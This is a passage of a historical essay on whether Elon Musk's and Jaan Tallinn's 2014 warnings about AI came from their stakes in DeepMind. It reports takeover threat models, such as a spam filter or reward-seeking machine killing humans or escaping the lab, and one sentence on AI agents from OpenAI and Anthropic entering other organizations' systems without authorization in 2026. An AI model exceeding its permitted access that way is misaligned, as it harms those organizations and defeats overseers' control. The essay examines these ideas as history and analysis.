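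Price and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Riley's *Huw Price* dates the centre's founding to 2012 and mentions AI and new biological threats among the subjects Price learned about.

According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, the founders wanted to use the university's standing to make the subject academically respectable, and to bring together people from different disciplines to study technological risks in the near and distant future. Cambridge had recently celebrated its 800th anniversary, and they hoped to make it more likely that someone would be around for its thousandth. Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast in 2026 that only a few small groups were working on AI risk when he started, and that he wanted to make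 universities in particular more aware of it.

DeepMind is not among these reasons. The omission is weak evidence, because Tallinn was a director in 2012 and could not have used confidential results to promote a new research centre. The taxi ride is better evidence that his concern did not come from access to the lab. Before he had a right to see any DeepMind board papers, he was already telling a stranger that AI might well kill him. He may have met Hassabis by then, so the conversation doesn't rule out all influence from the company. But he had given Karnofsky much the same estimate a few months earlier and had credited the Singularity Institute with showing him the problem.

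### The Future of Life Institute and Musk's gift

Tallinn co-founded his second organization, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. On Hsu's podcast he described it as a continuation of the work he began with CSER and a way to bring concern about AI into the mainstream. The institute later also campaigned for laws to regulate AI companies.

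Tallinn had left DeepMind's board only two months before that date, which could suggest a connection. An independent institute may have looked more useful to him than it had a year earlier, but he doesn't give this as a reason, and he had already helped to found a similar institute while he was on the board. His biography on the FLI website mentions DeepMind only in a list of his investment activities.

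By 2018 Tallinn was supporting almost only non-profit organizations. He explained at the conference that anyone who tries to optimize for two things at once will not be great at either, so a company that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to sacrifice some of one for the other. Five years later, he told Semafor that his earlier plan to influence an AGI company from its board had failed.

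Musk started funding safety research outside the AI companies in January 2015, a year after he and Tallinn had sold their shares in DeepMind. He gave $10 million to FLI, which Tallinn had co-founded, to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial to humanity. The gift was twice as large as his investment in DeepMind and about half of what his shares had been worth when Google bought the company.

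## Musk's public warnings of 2014 and the grounds he gave

When Musk gave $10 million to FLI in January 2015, he had been warning people about AI for roughly a year. He started with a joke in an interview and ended with a forecast that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years. He gave different reasons on different occasions, and cited what he knew about DeepMind only once.

| Date in 2014 | Setting | Musk's words | Ground he named |
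|---|---|---|---|
| January, day unknown | Huffington Post interview | "I hope the AI is nice to us" | None |
| 17 June | CNBC television | "There are some scary outcomes" | Film (*The Terminator*) |
| 2–3 August | Twitter | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Book (*Superintelligence*) |
| 2–3 August | Twitter, second message | "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" | None |
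| 8 October | Vanity Fair summit, San Francisco | "getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans" | None |
| 24 October | MIT symposium | "we are summoning the demon" | None |
| Mid-November | Email that appeared on Edge.org | "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" | Lab exposure |

### January to August: a joke, a film and a book

The January remark is the hardest to date precisely. It comes from a late-October news report, which a blog reprinted as *Summoning The Demon* (2014). The report mentions the Huffington Post interview only briefly, without giving the day or the question Musk was answering. News of DeepMind's sale broke on 26 January, so Musk could have made the remark before or after it.

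Emerj's long list of Musk's statements on AI doesn't include that interview. It begins on 12 April with an Inc. magazine video in which Musk talks to the investor Steve Jurvetson. Jurvetson mentions that SpaceX's data centre has a Cyberdyne Systems, named after the fictional company behind Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Emerj treats the video as Musk's first recorded expression of concern, but describes the exchange as playful.

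Musk was more serious on CNBC's *Closing Bell*, in an interview that Etopia News' *Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence responds to Musk’s concern* (2014) dates to 17 June. He had just explained why he invested in AI companies, and the hosts were surprised to hear him call AI dangerous. He told them there had been movies about it, such as *The Terminator*. In the version Fortune (2017) quoted, he added that there were "some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good.

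Musk cited *The Terminator* as an example of an accident, not as a prediction of a robot army. In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, her New York Times column of the following month, Dowd (2014) reported his explanation that the people who built the machines in the film had not expected them to turn evil. He compared this to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition.

Musk could easily have cited DeepMind here, since he had named it a moment earlier, but he chose a film instead. On live television, a well-known film is a much easier example than an unpublished experiment, so his choice reveals little about what had first worried him.

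In August Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that "we need to be super careful with AI". The book, by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, examines what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) dates the tweet to 2 August, but the copy in Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* is dated 3 August. The difference is probably due to time zones.

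Newcomb (2014) reported in the ABC News article *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that the book was not due out in the United States until 1 September. She wrote that Musk commented after reading it. If so, he had a British or an advance copy. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that a self-improving machine would try to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its purpose. Musk introduced that recommendation, preserved by The CEO Library, with the words "While on the subject of AI risk".

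His other tweet that weekend was gloomier. Musk hoped that humans were not merely the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, but he added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main operating system and then has nothing more to do. "Increasingly" implies that something had recently raised his estimate. Musk didn't say what, but it could have been Bostrom's book or news from an AI company.

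### Spam filters and demons

Walter Isaacson, later Musk's biographer, interviewed him on stage at Vanity Fair's New Establishment Summit in San Francisco in October. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* dates the conversation to Wednesday 8 October. Emerj gives 6 October and says the video went online two days later. The 8th is more likely, because it was a Wednesday and Fortune covered the talk on the morning of the 9th.

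Musk first said that AI was advancing much faster than almost anyone realized, "even within Silicon Valley", as quoted in Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*. When Isaacson asked why that was dangerous, Musk answered that a superintelligent machine would have a very bad effect if its utility function was detrimental to humanity, particularly if it was also improving itself.

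A utility function assigns a score to every possible outcome, and a machine that uses one chooses the action it expects to score highest. Musk's example, which made the audience laugh, was a program for getting rid of spam email. If the score depends only on how little spam arrives, an ordinary filter can improve it only by blocking messages, but a vastly more capable machine could also end spam by killing everyone. It could do this without hating anyone, because its designers left human survival out of the score.

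A similar example had already appeared in Pasick's article on the August tweets, which quoted Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, on an anti-virus program that checks incoming email. If someone made that program superintelligent, Armstrong said, it would realize that killing everybody and shutting down every computer would leave no viruses to filter. Whether or not Musk had read this, anyone interested in the subject could have found his argument and its technical terms without owning shares in DeepMind.

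Musk's claim that AI was moving faster than people in Silicon Valley realized implied that he had, or believed he had, information that most of them lacked. He did not tell the audience where it came from. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reports that he also admitted he might spend too much time reading science fiction.

Musk made his best-known statement 16 days later, on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* includes a transcript of the exchange, which begins more than an hour into the video. An audience member asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, and whether he thought it was nearly ready for widespread use.

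Musk answered neither question. He said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, "to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". He compared AI developers to the man in old stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but fails. When the questioner joked that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would not be going to Mars, Musk replied that HAL would be like a puppy dog by comparison.

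He did not mention DeepMind or any other company. The question about entering the field gave him an obvious opportunity, since he had already invested in it twice. He may have thought that aerospace engineers would not care about a start-up Google had bought, or may not have wanted to discuss former business partners in public. His silence shows only that he did not use his access to persuade this audience.

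The demon story could still be based partly on people Musk had met. Its main character understands the danger and trusts his own precautions, much like the DeepMind founders who asked Google for a safety board. Emerj suggests a literary source, Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, which came up in the discussion under Musk's August tweet, but both connections are guesses.

Musk's call for regulation in October was new, as he had offered CNBC no remedy in June. He seems to have been serious, because Live Science's reporter noticed that he was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

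### The email to Edge

Edge is a website on which scientists and writers discuss one another's ideas. In November 2014 it published "The Myth of AI", a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, along with replies from other contributors. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) describes the conversation as partly a response to much-repeated comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

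A reply from Musk appeared briefly below the conversation. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest text. Musk claimed that progress in artificial general intelligence was "incredibly fast", then made the remark about direct exposure to groups like DeepMind and called the pace "close to exponential". He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or ten years at most, which meant between 2019 and 2024. He added that he was normally very much in favour of technology, had "never raised this issue until recent months", and was not crying wolf about something he did not understand.

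In a second paragraph, he said he believed that the leading AI companies recognized the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. The companies thought they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet, but Musk wrote that this "remains to be seen".

Copies of the text differ. The sentence about "recent months" also appears in Langley's article, *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years*, but not in Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* or in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Both shorter copies have "The" where Musk must have meant "They", so they probably come from the same hasty transcription of a screenshot. The longer text is more trustworthy, because a transcriber is more likely to skip a sentence than to invent one. The shorter copies also have "artificial intelligence" where SlashGear has "artificial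 general intelligence", but this hardly matters, because in every version Musk adds that he is not referring to narrow AI.

The phrase "recent months" fits the public record fairly well. CNBC had interviewed Musk five months earlier, and he could easily have forgotten or discounted the January joke. The phrase does not contradict the stories in which he and Hassabis discussed the danger in 2012, because he was writing about when he began to raise the issue, and someone can worry for years before mentioning it.

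Someone at Edge almost certainly posted the comment, although Business Insider reported that Musk did so himself. Nieman Reports describes Edge as a read-only site where readers cannot post directly. Business Insider also reported that the comment vanished within minutes, and someone at Edge must have taken it down. Some readers on LessWrong suspected a hoax, since anybody could have emailed Edge in Musk's name.

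Musk's representatives soon confirmed to John Paczkowski of Re/code that the words were genuine, as Bednar reported for the science website redOrbit. Musk had emailed them to Edge's founder, John Brockman, and had not intended them for publication. His representatives also said he planned a longer blog post on the subject. Emerj's list, which continues into 2017, includes no such post, although Emerj does not claim the list is complete.

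A spokesperson has an obvious reason to call an embarrassing forecast private, but the swift removal supports that explanation, and Musk did not disown what he had written. It is less clear how private he meant the email to be. Brockman runs a publication to which Musk had long contributed, according to Langley. Musk's appeals not to dismiss him as a technophobe or an alarmist also suggest he expected sceptical readers. He may have been trying out an argument he meant to publish later in a more careful form.

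If the spokesperson was right, in 2014 Musk cited his access to DeepMind as a reason to believe him only in an email to one man, which became public by mistake. This gives the email some value as evidence of what he really thought, because people tend to be franker with an acquaintance than in public. It also makes it hard to argue that Musk used his inside knowledge that year to win over the public.

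The forecast in particular did not come from Bostrom, who, according to MIRI's article, expected human-level AI later than most leading AI scientists did. In a survey of the most-cited scientists in the field, the median reply gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, the end of Musk's ten-year limit, and a 50% chance by 2050. But Musk had predicted something "seriously dangerous", which, as the LessWrong poster observed, could mean a disaster far smaller than the arrival of superintelligence.

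### Investor or famous entrepreneur

Musk mentioned DeepMind in June and November, the same months in which reporters presented him as one of its investors. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014), an Entrepreneur article published the day after the CNBC interview, introduced him as an investor in DeepMind and Vicarious.

By August, press reports no longer linked Musk to DeepMind. Newcomb called him the "billionaire founder of Tesla and SpaceX", and Pasick compared him to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man in the comic books. Both attributed his warning to Bostrom's book, and neither mentioned DeepMind.

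In October, Geier, Shortlist and The Daily Dot also left DeepMind out, as did Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Live Science came closer by mentioning Musk's investment in Vicarious and quoting his wish to keep an eye on AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that he invested in companies working on AI but did not name them. It explained his concern by saying he had "apparently done some heavy reading of late".

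Musk mentioned DeepMind again in the Edge email. Bednar quoted Justin Moyer of The Washington Post, who pointed out that Musk had invested in DeepMind and now seemed to be criticizing it. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says the pace of progress is 'close to exponential'* also called him an early investor in the company. But SlashGear, Langley and Business Insider quoted his words about direct exposure without explaining why he might have had any. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* described him only as the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX.

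Even people who followed the subject could miss Musk's connection to DeepMind. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked why he would have direct exposure to the company, then added a correction: "Ok, he is an investor. I had missed that." Musk was by then a former investor.

For most of the year, the public knew Musk for cars and rockets and had little reason to think his warnings drew on what he had seen inside a laboratory. The idea that something at DeepMind had alarmed him spread only in November. Paczkowski wondered "what the hell is going on over there that has so unsettled him", but he was guessing from the email and had no independent information about DeepMind's work.

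Some coverage makes the email look like better evidence than it is. Musk told CNBC in June that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, and he made the claim about speed five months later, in the Edge text. Bednar ran the two together as though Musk had written both in November, so a reader would conclude that Musk had explained in a single statement why he invested and what he had learned.

Business Insider also changed the email's meaning. Its headline announced that killer robots would be here within five years, but the email does not mention robots. Musk's reference to *The Terminator* had made this kind of misreading easy.

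### Attention for Bostrom, Oxford and Cambridge

Emerj judged that the CNBC interview made little impression on the press and that the MIT symposium was the first to set off heavy coverage. Dowd's 2017 profile likewise said that Musk's views "first went viral" after MIT, in a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat*. Musk's June remarks on CNBC did reach some specialists. On 23 June, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, responded to them on the association's behalf when Etopia News asked.

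The August tweet brought more attention to the researchers whose ideas Musk was recommending. Pasick spent most of his article on their arguments. He explained Bostrom's point that a superintelligence need not share any human values and could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. He also quoted Daniel Dewey of FHI, who doubted that a machine built only to answer questions would be safe. Dewey imagined one whose reward was the press of a button. It might escape from the laboratory, turn much of the Earth into machinery for guarding and pressing the button, and treat humans as a threat. Karnofsky had proposed a similar machine to Tallinn in 2011 as the safer kind. Many of Pasick's readers must have been meeting the argument for the first time.

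Emerj says the tweet probably helped *Superintelligence* sell, but gives no sales figures. In late October, The Christian Science Monitor was still directing readers to the book and to Barrat's. It also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thought worrying about AI was irrelevant compared with government surveillance and wars, and that people might well pollute the Earth beyond repair before the technology worked.

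MIRI complained that some contributors to the Edge conversation had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*, the book Musk had recommended. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since being clever does not give a machine a desire for power. MIRI replied that Bostrom, the book's author, agreed with Pinker about this. The worry was that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and when nobody can interfere, so a machine could take over without wanting power for its own sake. Pinker's objection therefore applies to the popular image of *The Terminator* but not to Musk's example of the spam filter.

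Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book also brought publicity to CSER, Tallinn's Cambridge centre, because Bostrom was on its board. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a notice posted on 5 August, reported that Tech Times and Business Insider had cited FHI and CSER as two of the few research centres working on these questions.

After the MIT symposium, CSER disclosed in a second notice that Musk had joined its advisory board "several months ago". So in 2014 or shortly before, well ahead of his gift to FLI, Musk had become an adviser to a centre that Tallinn co-founded. CSER mentioned Musk's investment in Vicarious and his tweet about Bostrom, but not DeepMind.

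## The case that access to DeepMind produced the warnings

By the end of 2014, Musk and Tallinn had two things in common. Both had owned shares in DeepMind, and Musk was now an adviser to the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found. A simple way to connect these facts is to suppose that something in the laboratory alarmed both men. This access explanation has four premises:

1. DeepMind's investors saw progress that the public could not see.
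2. That progress was evidence that AI would become dangerous, perhaps soon.
3. Seeing it changed the investors' minds.
4. Because they had changed their minds, they warned the public.

Musk supplied much of this argument himself when he told Edge that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing. He added that he had never raised the issue "until recent months", which is consistent with his having just learned something new. In July 2017 he similarly told a meeting of American state governors that he had "exposure to the very cutting edge AI" and thought people should be really concerned about it, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* (2017). Kahn extended the explanation to Tallinn in Fortune in 2020.

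An alarm like this has a respectable precedent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also replied to the Edge conversation, opened by quoting the physicist Leo Szilard on an experiment in 1939. Szilard and a colleague had seen flashes on a screen, which meant that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons and that a chain reaction was probably possible. Szilard had little doubt that the world was headed for grief. For a short time, a few physicists had evidence about nuclear weapons that nobody else could have had. If Musk saw something comparable at DeepMind, people had good reason to listen to him.

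### What was still private when Musk spoke

DeepMind's investors had information in 2013 that the public lacked, but much of it had been published by the time Musk was warning people on television.

| Date | Musk's statement | DeepMind work already public | What he might still have known privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | "Scary outcomes" | The Atari method and scores on seven games | Results on more games |
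| November 2014 | "Direct exposure" | The same | Results on more games, if his contacts still talked to him |
| July 2017 | "Very cutting edge AI" | Scores on 49 games, and a program that had beaten a Go champion | Nothing from his shares, which he had given up in 2014 |

When Musk wrote to Edge, the Atari paper had been public for 11 months. The most important result known to be unpublished then was the extension of that work to 49 games. Musk was no longer a shareholder, but Hassabis or Nosek could have told him about it.

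Musk stayed in contact with the company after the sale. *Book review*, a LessWrong reader's account of Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*, quotes a passage about a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX in 2015. Musk attended and heard the company's plans before he co-founded OpenAI. The meeting came too late to explain the warnings of 2014, but it shows that someone at DeepMind was still willing to share information with him after he had sold his shares.

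Investors who followed DeepMind over time could also have learned how quickly it was progressing by comparing its work in spring with its work in autumn. A reader of the 2013 paper saw only how well the agent played at one point in time. Musk was making a claim about speed, so this kind of access would have helped him most.

Musk was a shareholder for ten months at most before the sale, and for less than two if he bought his shares in the last allotment of 2013, so he had little time to use his access. He may have followed the company informally since 2012, but even that is a short time in which to conclude that growth is "close to exponential". Two measurements fit an exponential curve and a straight line equally well, so an observer needs at least a third to tell them apart.

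It is also unclear what Musk would have measured. A LessWrong reader asked this in November 2014 and doubted that counts of published papers or patents usefully measured knowledge. Scores in Breakout and Pong do not share a common scale either. Musk probably meant that he was impressed by how quickly DeepMind's work had improved, which could be true even if he had calculated nothing.

The founders' expectations were already public. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 in a 2009 talk and warned that people might be unable to control it. A video of the talk is online. When an audience member asked how to prevent this, Legg, almost giggling, asked the same question back. Musk's range of 2019 to 2024 was considerably earlier than Legg's date. If Musk got it from the founders, at least one of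 them must have become much more pessimistic about the time left, and there is no record of that.

### From Atari games to general AI

Musk told Edge that he was not talking about narrow AI, but the best-documented work he could have seen at DeepMind was the Atari agent. Several LessWrong readers doubted that the company's work supported a forecast about general AI.

One reader, who claimed a technical background in AI, wrote that DeepMind's work was based on narrow techniques such as machine learning. The reader argued that the remaining problems were massive and would take longer than five or ten years to solve, and that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet any time soon. Another pointed out that AI was not Musk's field, and that watching demonstrations and chatting with chief executives did not make him an expert.

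Another reader wondered how Musk would have reacted to older programs. In 1981 and 1982 the program Eurisko won the American championship of a space-combat game in which players design their own fleets. The same reader said that in 2005 an algorithm by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, running on a desktop computer, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Either program could have amazed a visitor, but neither led to general AI within ten years.

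The comparison with Eurisko is a little unfair to DeepMind. Eurisko's programmer had to give it the rules of the game, whereas the Atari agent had little more than the screen and the score. More importantly, DeepMind used the same method for every game, so researchers could have the agent learn an eighth game without first working out how to play it themselves. An observer in 2013 could reasonably see that as a real step towards generality, since the hard part of AI had so often been the work people had to redo for each new task.

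Schmidhuber's algorithm is harder to dismiss because it was, in one sense, more general than DeepMind's. A universal search tries possible programs and gives simpler ones more time. If a program exists that solves a problem, and a computer can check the solution, the search will in principle eventually find such a program. But the number of candidates doubles with every binary digit of program length, so the search soon becomes impractical. A method can therefore be extremely general and still achieve very little. The Atari agent was impressive because it used a fairly general method and also beat a human expert at some games.

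But each trained network was still specialized for one game. In 2017, a Slashdot reader similarly complained that Google's Go program could play only Go and that its developers had to spend a long time retraining it for anything else. Another reader replied that nobody knew how far away human-level AI was, and that one clever change to existing methods might make a large difference. The Go program had also beaten the top players sooner than many researchers had expected.

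Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives a rough idea of how strong the Atari result would have had to be to justify Musk's forecast:

$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid E)}{P(\text{not soon}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{not soon})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{soon})}{P(E\mid \text{not soon})}$$

Here *E* is the success of the Atari agent, and "soon" means that human-level AI arrives within ten years. The 10% chance from the survey of leading AI scientists is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that an agent like DeepMind's was three times as likely to appear in a world where human-level AI was less than ten years away as in one where it was further off. The odds would then rise to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. An increase from 10% to 25% after one result would justify more concern.

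Musk wrote "10 years at most", which suggests a probability of 90% or more. To raise a probability of 10% to 90%, the Atari agent would have to be 81 times as likely to appear if human-level AI was close as if it was far off. This is hard to believe, because somebody could easily have built a good Atari player even if human-level AI was 50 years away. Musk may have started from a higher figure or seen other work, and serious danger might come before human-level AI. But the agent alone supports only a moderate increase in concern, much less than his deadline implies.

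Even convincing evidence of fast progress would not show that AI was dangerous. One participant in the LessWrong discussion claimed that machines could outperform people by 2018, so Musk was "not that off the mark" about timing, but dismissed the dangers as exaggerated. Connecting fast progress to danger requires an argument about what a very capable machine would do, such as Musk's example of the spam filter. Similarly, the flashes in Szilard's experiment frightened him because he had been thinking about chain reactions for years, and someone without that theory would have seen only a flickering screen. An investor who watched DeepMind's agent tunnel through a wall of bricks would also have needed some reason to connect it with human extinction.

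### Whether the lab changed anyone's mind

Kahn, writing in Fortune, gave the most direct statement of the access explanation and applied it to both men. He wrote that, "like Musk", Tallinn had his fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity "first ignited" by his experience as an early investor in DeepMind. Kahn interviewed Tallinn for the article, which was about a gift of cryptocurrency to Faculty AI, a London company, but he made the claim about DeepMind in his own words rather than quoting Tallinn.

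Access to DeepMind cannot have started Tallinn's worry about AI, because Yudkowsky had convinced him before the company existed. His two years as a director may have made him more or less worried. Kahn's claim about Musk is also weak evidence, because Kahn gave no source for it and named Bostrom as another influence on Musk.

A proper test of whether access to DeepMind changed Musk's view would compare his estimate of the danger before he invested with one from afterwards, but only the later estimate exists. His stated reason for investing implies that he was already worried, so access can at most have increased his worry, as his remarks to Vanity Fair suggest it did.

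Musk's 2017 remarks to the governors support this case less than they seem to. By then he had not owned DeepMind shares for more than three years. He had since co-founded OpenAI and attended the meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and he did not specify which laboratory's work he meant. He may well have seen impressive unpublished research, but the remarks are not evidence of what he saw at DeepMind in 2013. They show that he was still using the same argument when his access came from somewhere else. He also complained that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger seemed "so ethereal".

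Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was in a good position to judge that argument because his company had its own AI laboratory and had tried to buy DeepMind. In July 2017, when asked about Musk's remarks, he said he was optimistic and called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible", according to Slashdot. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

Musk may have been right about that. According to the summary of Mallaby's account in *Book review*, although Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. But if Zuckerberg had plenty of exposure to advanced AI and still misunderstood it, exposure does not reliably lead to good judgement. The LessWrong reader who dismissed Musk's demonstrations and chats with chief executives had made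 the same point about Musk.

### The ten-year forecast

The forecast in Musk's Edge email is the only part of his claim that can now be checked against events, because its outer limit of ten years passed in November 2024.

Whether he was wrong depends on what he meant by "something seriously dangerous". The LessWrong poster who reported the email thought the phrase could mean anything from the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped American share prices plunge and recover within an hour, to the end of humanity. Smaller accidents did happen, such as when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but that car used narrow AI, which Musk had excluded.

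A more generous reading is that the danger lay in building a certain kind of system, whether or not it caused a disaster, but it is hard to think of an event that would have proved that forecast wrong. By 2023 companies were selling chatbots that could handle a wide range of tasks, and the open letter that Tallinn wanted AI companies to sign called for a pause in work on more advanced ones. Musk's defenders could call that "seriously dangerous", but this would be an opinion about chatbots. The rest of the email also suggests that he meant something more dramatic, because he went on to discuss digital superintelligences escaping onto the internet.

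No general AI had caused a disaster of that kind by November 2024, so on the most natural reading his prediction was wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without authorization, but those intrusions happened after the ten years had ended.

One LessWrong reader proposed a bet to test whether Musk meant his warning. The reader would pay Musk $100 immediately, and Musk would pay back an enormous sum if there was no AGI in ten years. Musk would be paid first because money might be worthless if he turned out to be right. The reader doubted that Musk would accept, or that he cared enough about money for a bet to reveal what he believed.

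Musk's access to DeepMind was still useful, even though he got the date wrong. Someone inside a laboratory can learn what its programs do and how quickly they are improving, but to forecast a date he also needs to know how much work remains, and nobody at DeepMind could have shown Musk that. He may have been right that AI was moving faster than most people realized and still have badly underestimated the remaining work. DeepMind's victory over a Go champion in 2016 is some evidence that he was right about the speed.

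A decade without serious danger is also weak evidence about how well informed a forecaster was. Suppose that in 2014 a person with good access would have put the chance of serious danger within ten years at 30%, and a person without access would have put it at 10%. The first would have given a 70% chance that nothing would happen, and the second 90%, so ten uneventful years only slightly favour the second person. Those years count heavily against somebody who was nearly certain of danger, as Musk's "at most" implies he was, so the obvious lesson is that he was overconfident.

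### Investors who saw as much

If access to DeepMind was enough to produce a public warning, other investors should have given one too. Peter Thiel, whose firm held a far larger stake than Musk did, is the best documented of these investors.

Boston University's *The BUzz Lab Presents* (2014) dates Thiel's talk there to 9 December 2014, less than a month after Musk's email appeared on Edge. An audience member asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk, his former PayPal colleague. Thiel compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing on Earth, when people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly and only later think about the economy. He said AI was probably the one area of technology that worried him, because nobody had any idea how to make it friendly. But he worried less than Musk did because he thought general AI was unlikely to arrive any time soon.

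Thiel became no more alarmed in 2015. The abstract of his March lecture, *Back to the Future* (2015), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, put the replacement of humanity by AI among "very long term nightmares" and said that people were neglecting the next 20 years. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him which breakthrough might end what Thiel saw as decades of technological stagnation, and he replied that "AI feels slightly overhyped". Ngo and Nixon, who compiled Thiel's statements on progress, date that conversation to 2015 and quote him as also saying that AI was "still quite a bit further away than people think".

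Thiel gave fuller reasons in a 2016 interview that Ngo and Nixon include. He said that in 1970, and again in 1980, people had expected machines to match human abilities within a decade. He also suspected that fear of runaway technology is greatest when a boom is about to end. In the spring of 2000, many people in Silicon Valley read an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, about machines making humans unnecessary. Thiel thought they should have been asking whether internet companies had workable business models.

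Thiel agreed with Musk that general AI could be very dangerous but disagreed about when it would arrive. This is a problem for the access explanation, because the pace of progress is what investors were supposed to be able to see. Thiel had long believed that technology was advancing too slowly, and Musk had long been interested in threats to human survival. Each may have interpreted what he heard about DeepMind in line with what he already believed.

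Thiel may also have looked less closely than Musk. *Book review* reports that Mallaby found Thiel no longer wanted to invest by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. He had liked the company in 2010 partly because so few people believed in its goal. The reviewer understands the complaint about the price but finds it bizarre that anyone could have called DeepMind mainstream in 2012.

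Founders Fund had been expected to lead the third round, which normally means negotiating the price and investing the most, but it withdrew from that role at the last minute. Mallaby told Ferriss that the fund still put money in. The two accounts are compatible. Thiel did not want his partners to vote on investments, because he thought voting would leave the fund with companies nobody objected to. Nosek could therefore have kept backing DeepMind after Thiel lost interest.

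Thiel's objection to the price suggests that nothing he had heard by late 2012 had persuaded him that AGI was close. An investor who thought the company might build AGI within ten years would hardly have found its shares expensive, since AGI would be worth far more than anything else in his portfolio. The objection predates the Atari results of 2013, so it doesn't show what he would have made of them, although by December 2014 he had read or heard enough to have an opinion on AGI's timing.

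Nosek is a better test of how close contact affected an investor. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek flew to London for board meetings and came back "buzzing with excitement", while the partners who stayed behind remained sceptical and asked whether there would ever be a product. This exasperated Hassabis, who expected AGI to change or replace every existing product. Access made Nosek more enthusiastic, and by Mallaby's account this had as much to do with spending time with Hassabis as with anything DeepMind had built. Nosek could also have been worried, but his views on AI risk at the time are not well documented.

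The other two cases are weaker. The user-edited database LittleSis lists Horizons Ventures, the Hong Kong investment firm co-founded by Solina Chau, among DeepMind's owners. Chau was not a director, and it is unclear how much she saw. David Gammon, a financier and one of DeepMind's first directors, had left the board by January 2012, probably before there was much to see. He told Mallaby that AGI had "a deeply religious aspect" and was about finding God's algorithm. This explains why the project attracted him but doesn't show whether he thought it was dangerous.

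Chau, Gammon and Nosek are not known for public warnings about AI. Their apparent silence proves little, since directors had a duty of confidentiality and reporters were much more likely to ask Musk for his views. Thiel's case is stronger evidence because he was asked and he answered. He had a larger stake than Musk and a close colleague on the board, but he still thought AGI was far away. Access to DeepMind was therefore not enough to make an investor expect danger within a decade.

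Access to DeepMind may still have been necessary for Musk. A person who already believed that AI could turn on humanity might react strongly to a video that merely impressed somebody else. Without his shares and his conversations with Hassabis and Nosek, Musk might have regarded the danger as real but remote, as Thiel did, and kept his concern to himself. The short deadline is the part of his warnings that most plausibly depended on DeepMind. He did not get it from Bostrom, and in 2014 he gave it only in the email to Edge. His examples of *The Terminator* and the spam filter, and his call for regulation, required no knowledge of what the company was doing.

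## The case that the ideas came before the investments

According to the ideas-first explanation, arguments about superintelligence that had circulated in a small group since the 1990s drew some of its members to found DeepMind and others to fund it, and a few of these people later warned the public. If this is right, we can learn from the warnings what sort of person bought shares in an AGI company in 2011 or 2013, but very little about what the company had built.

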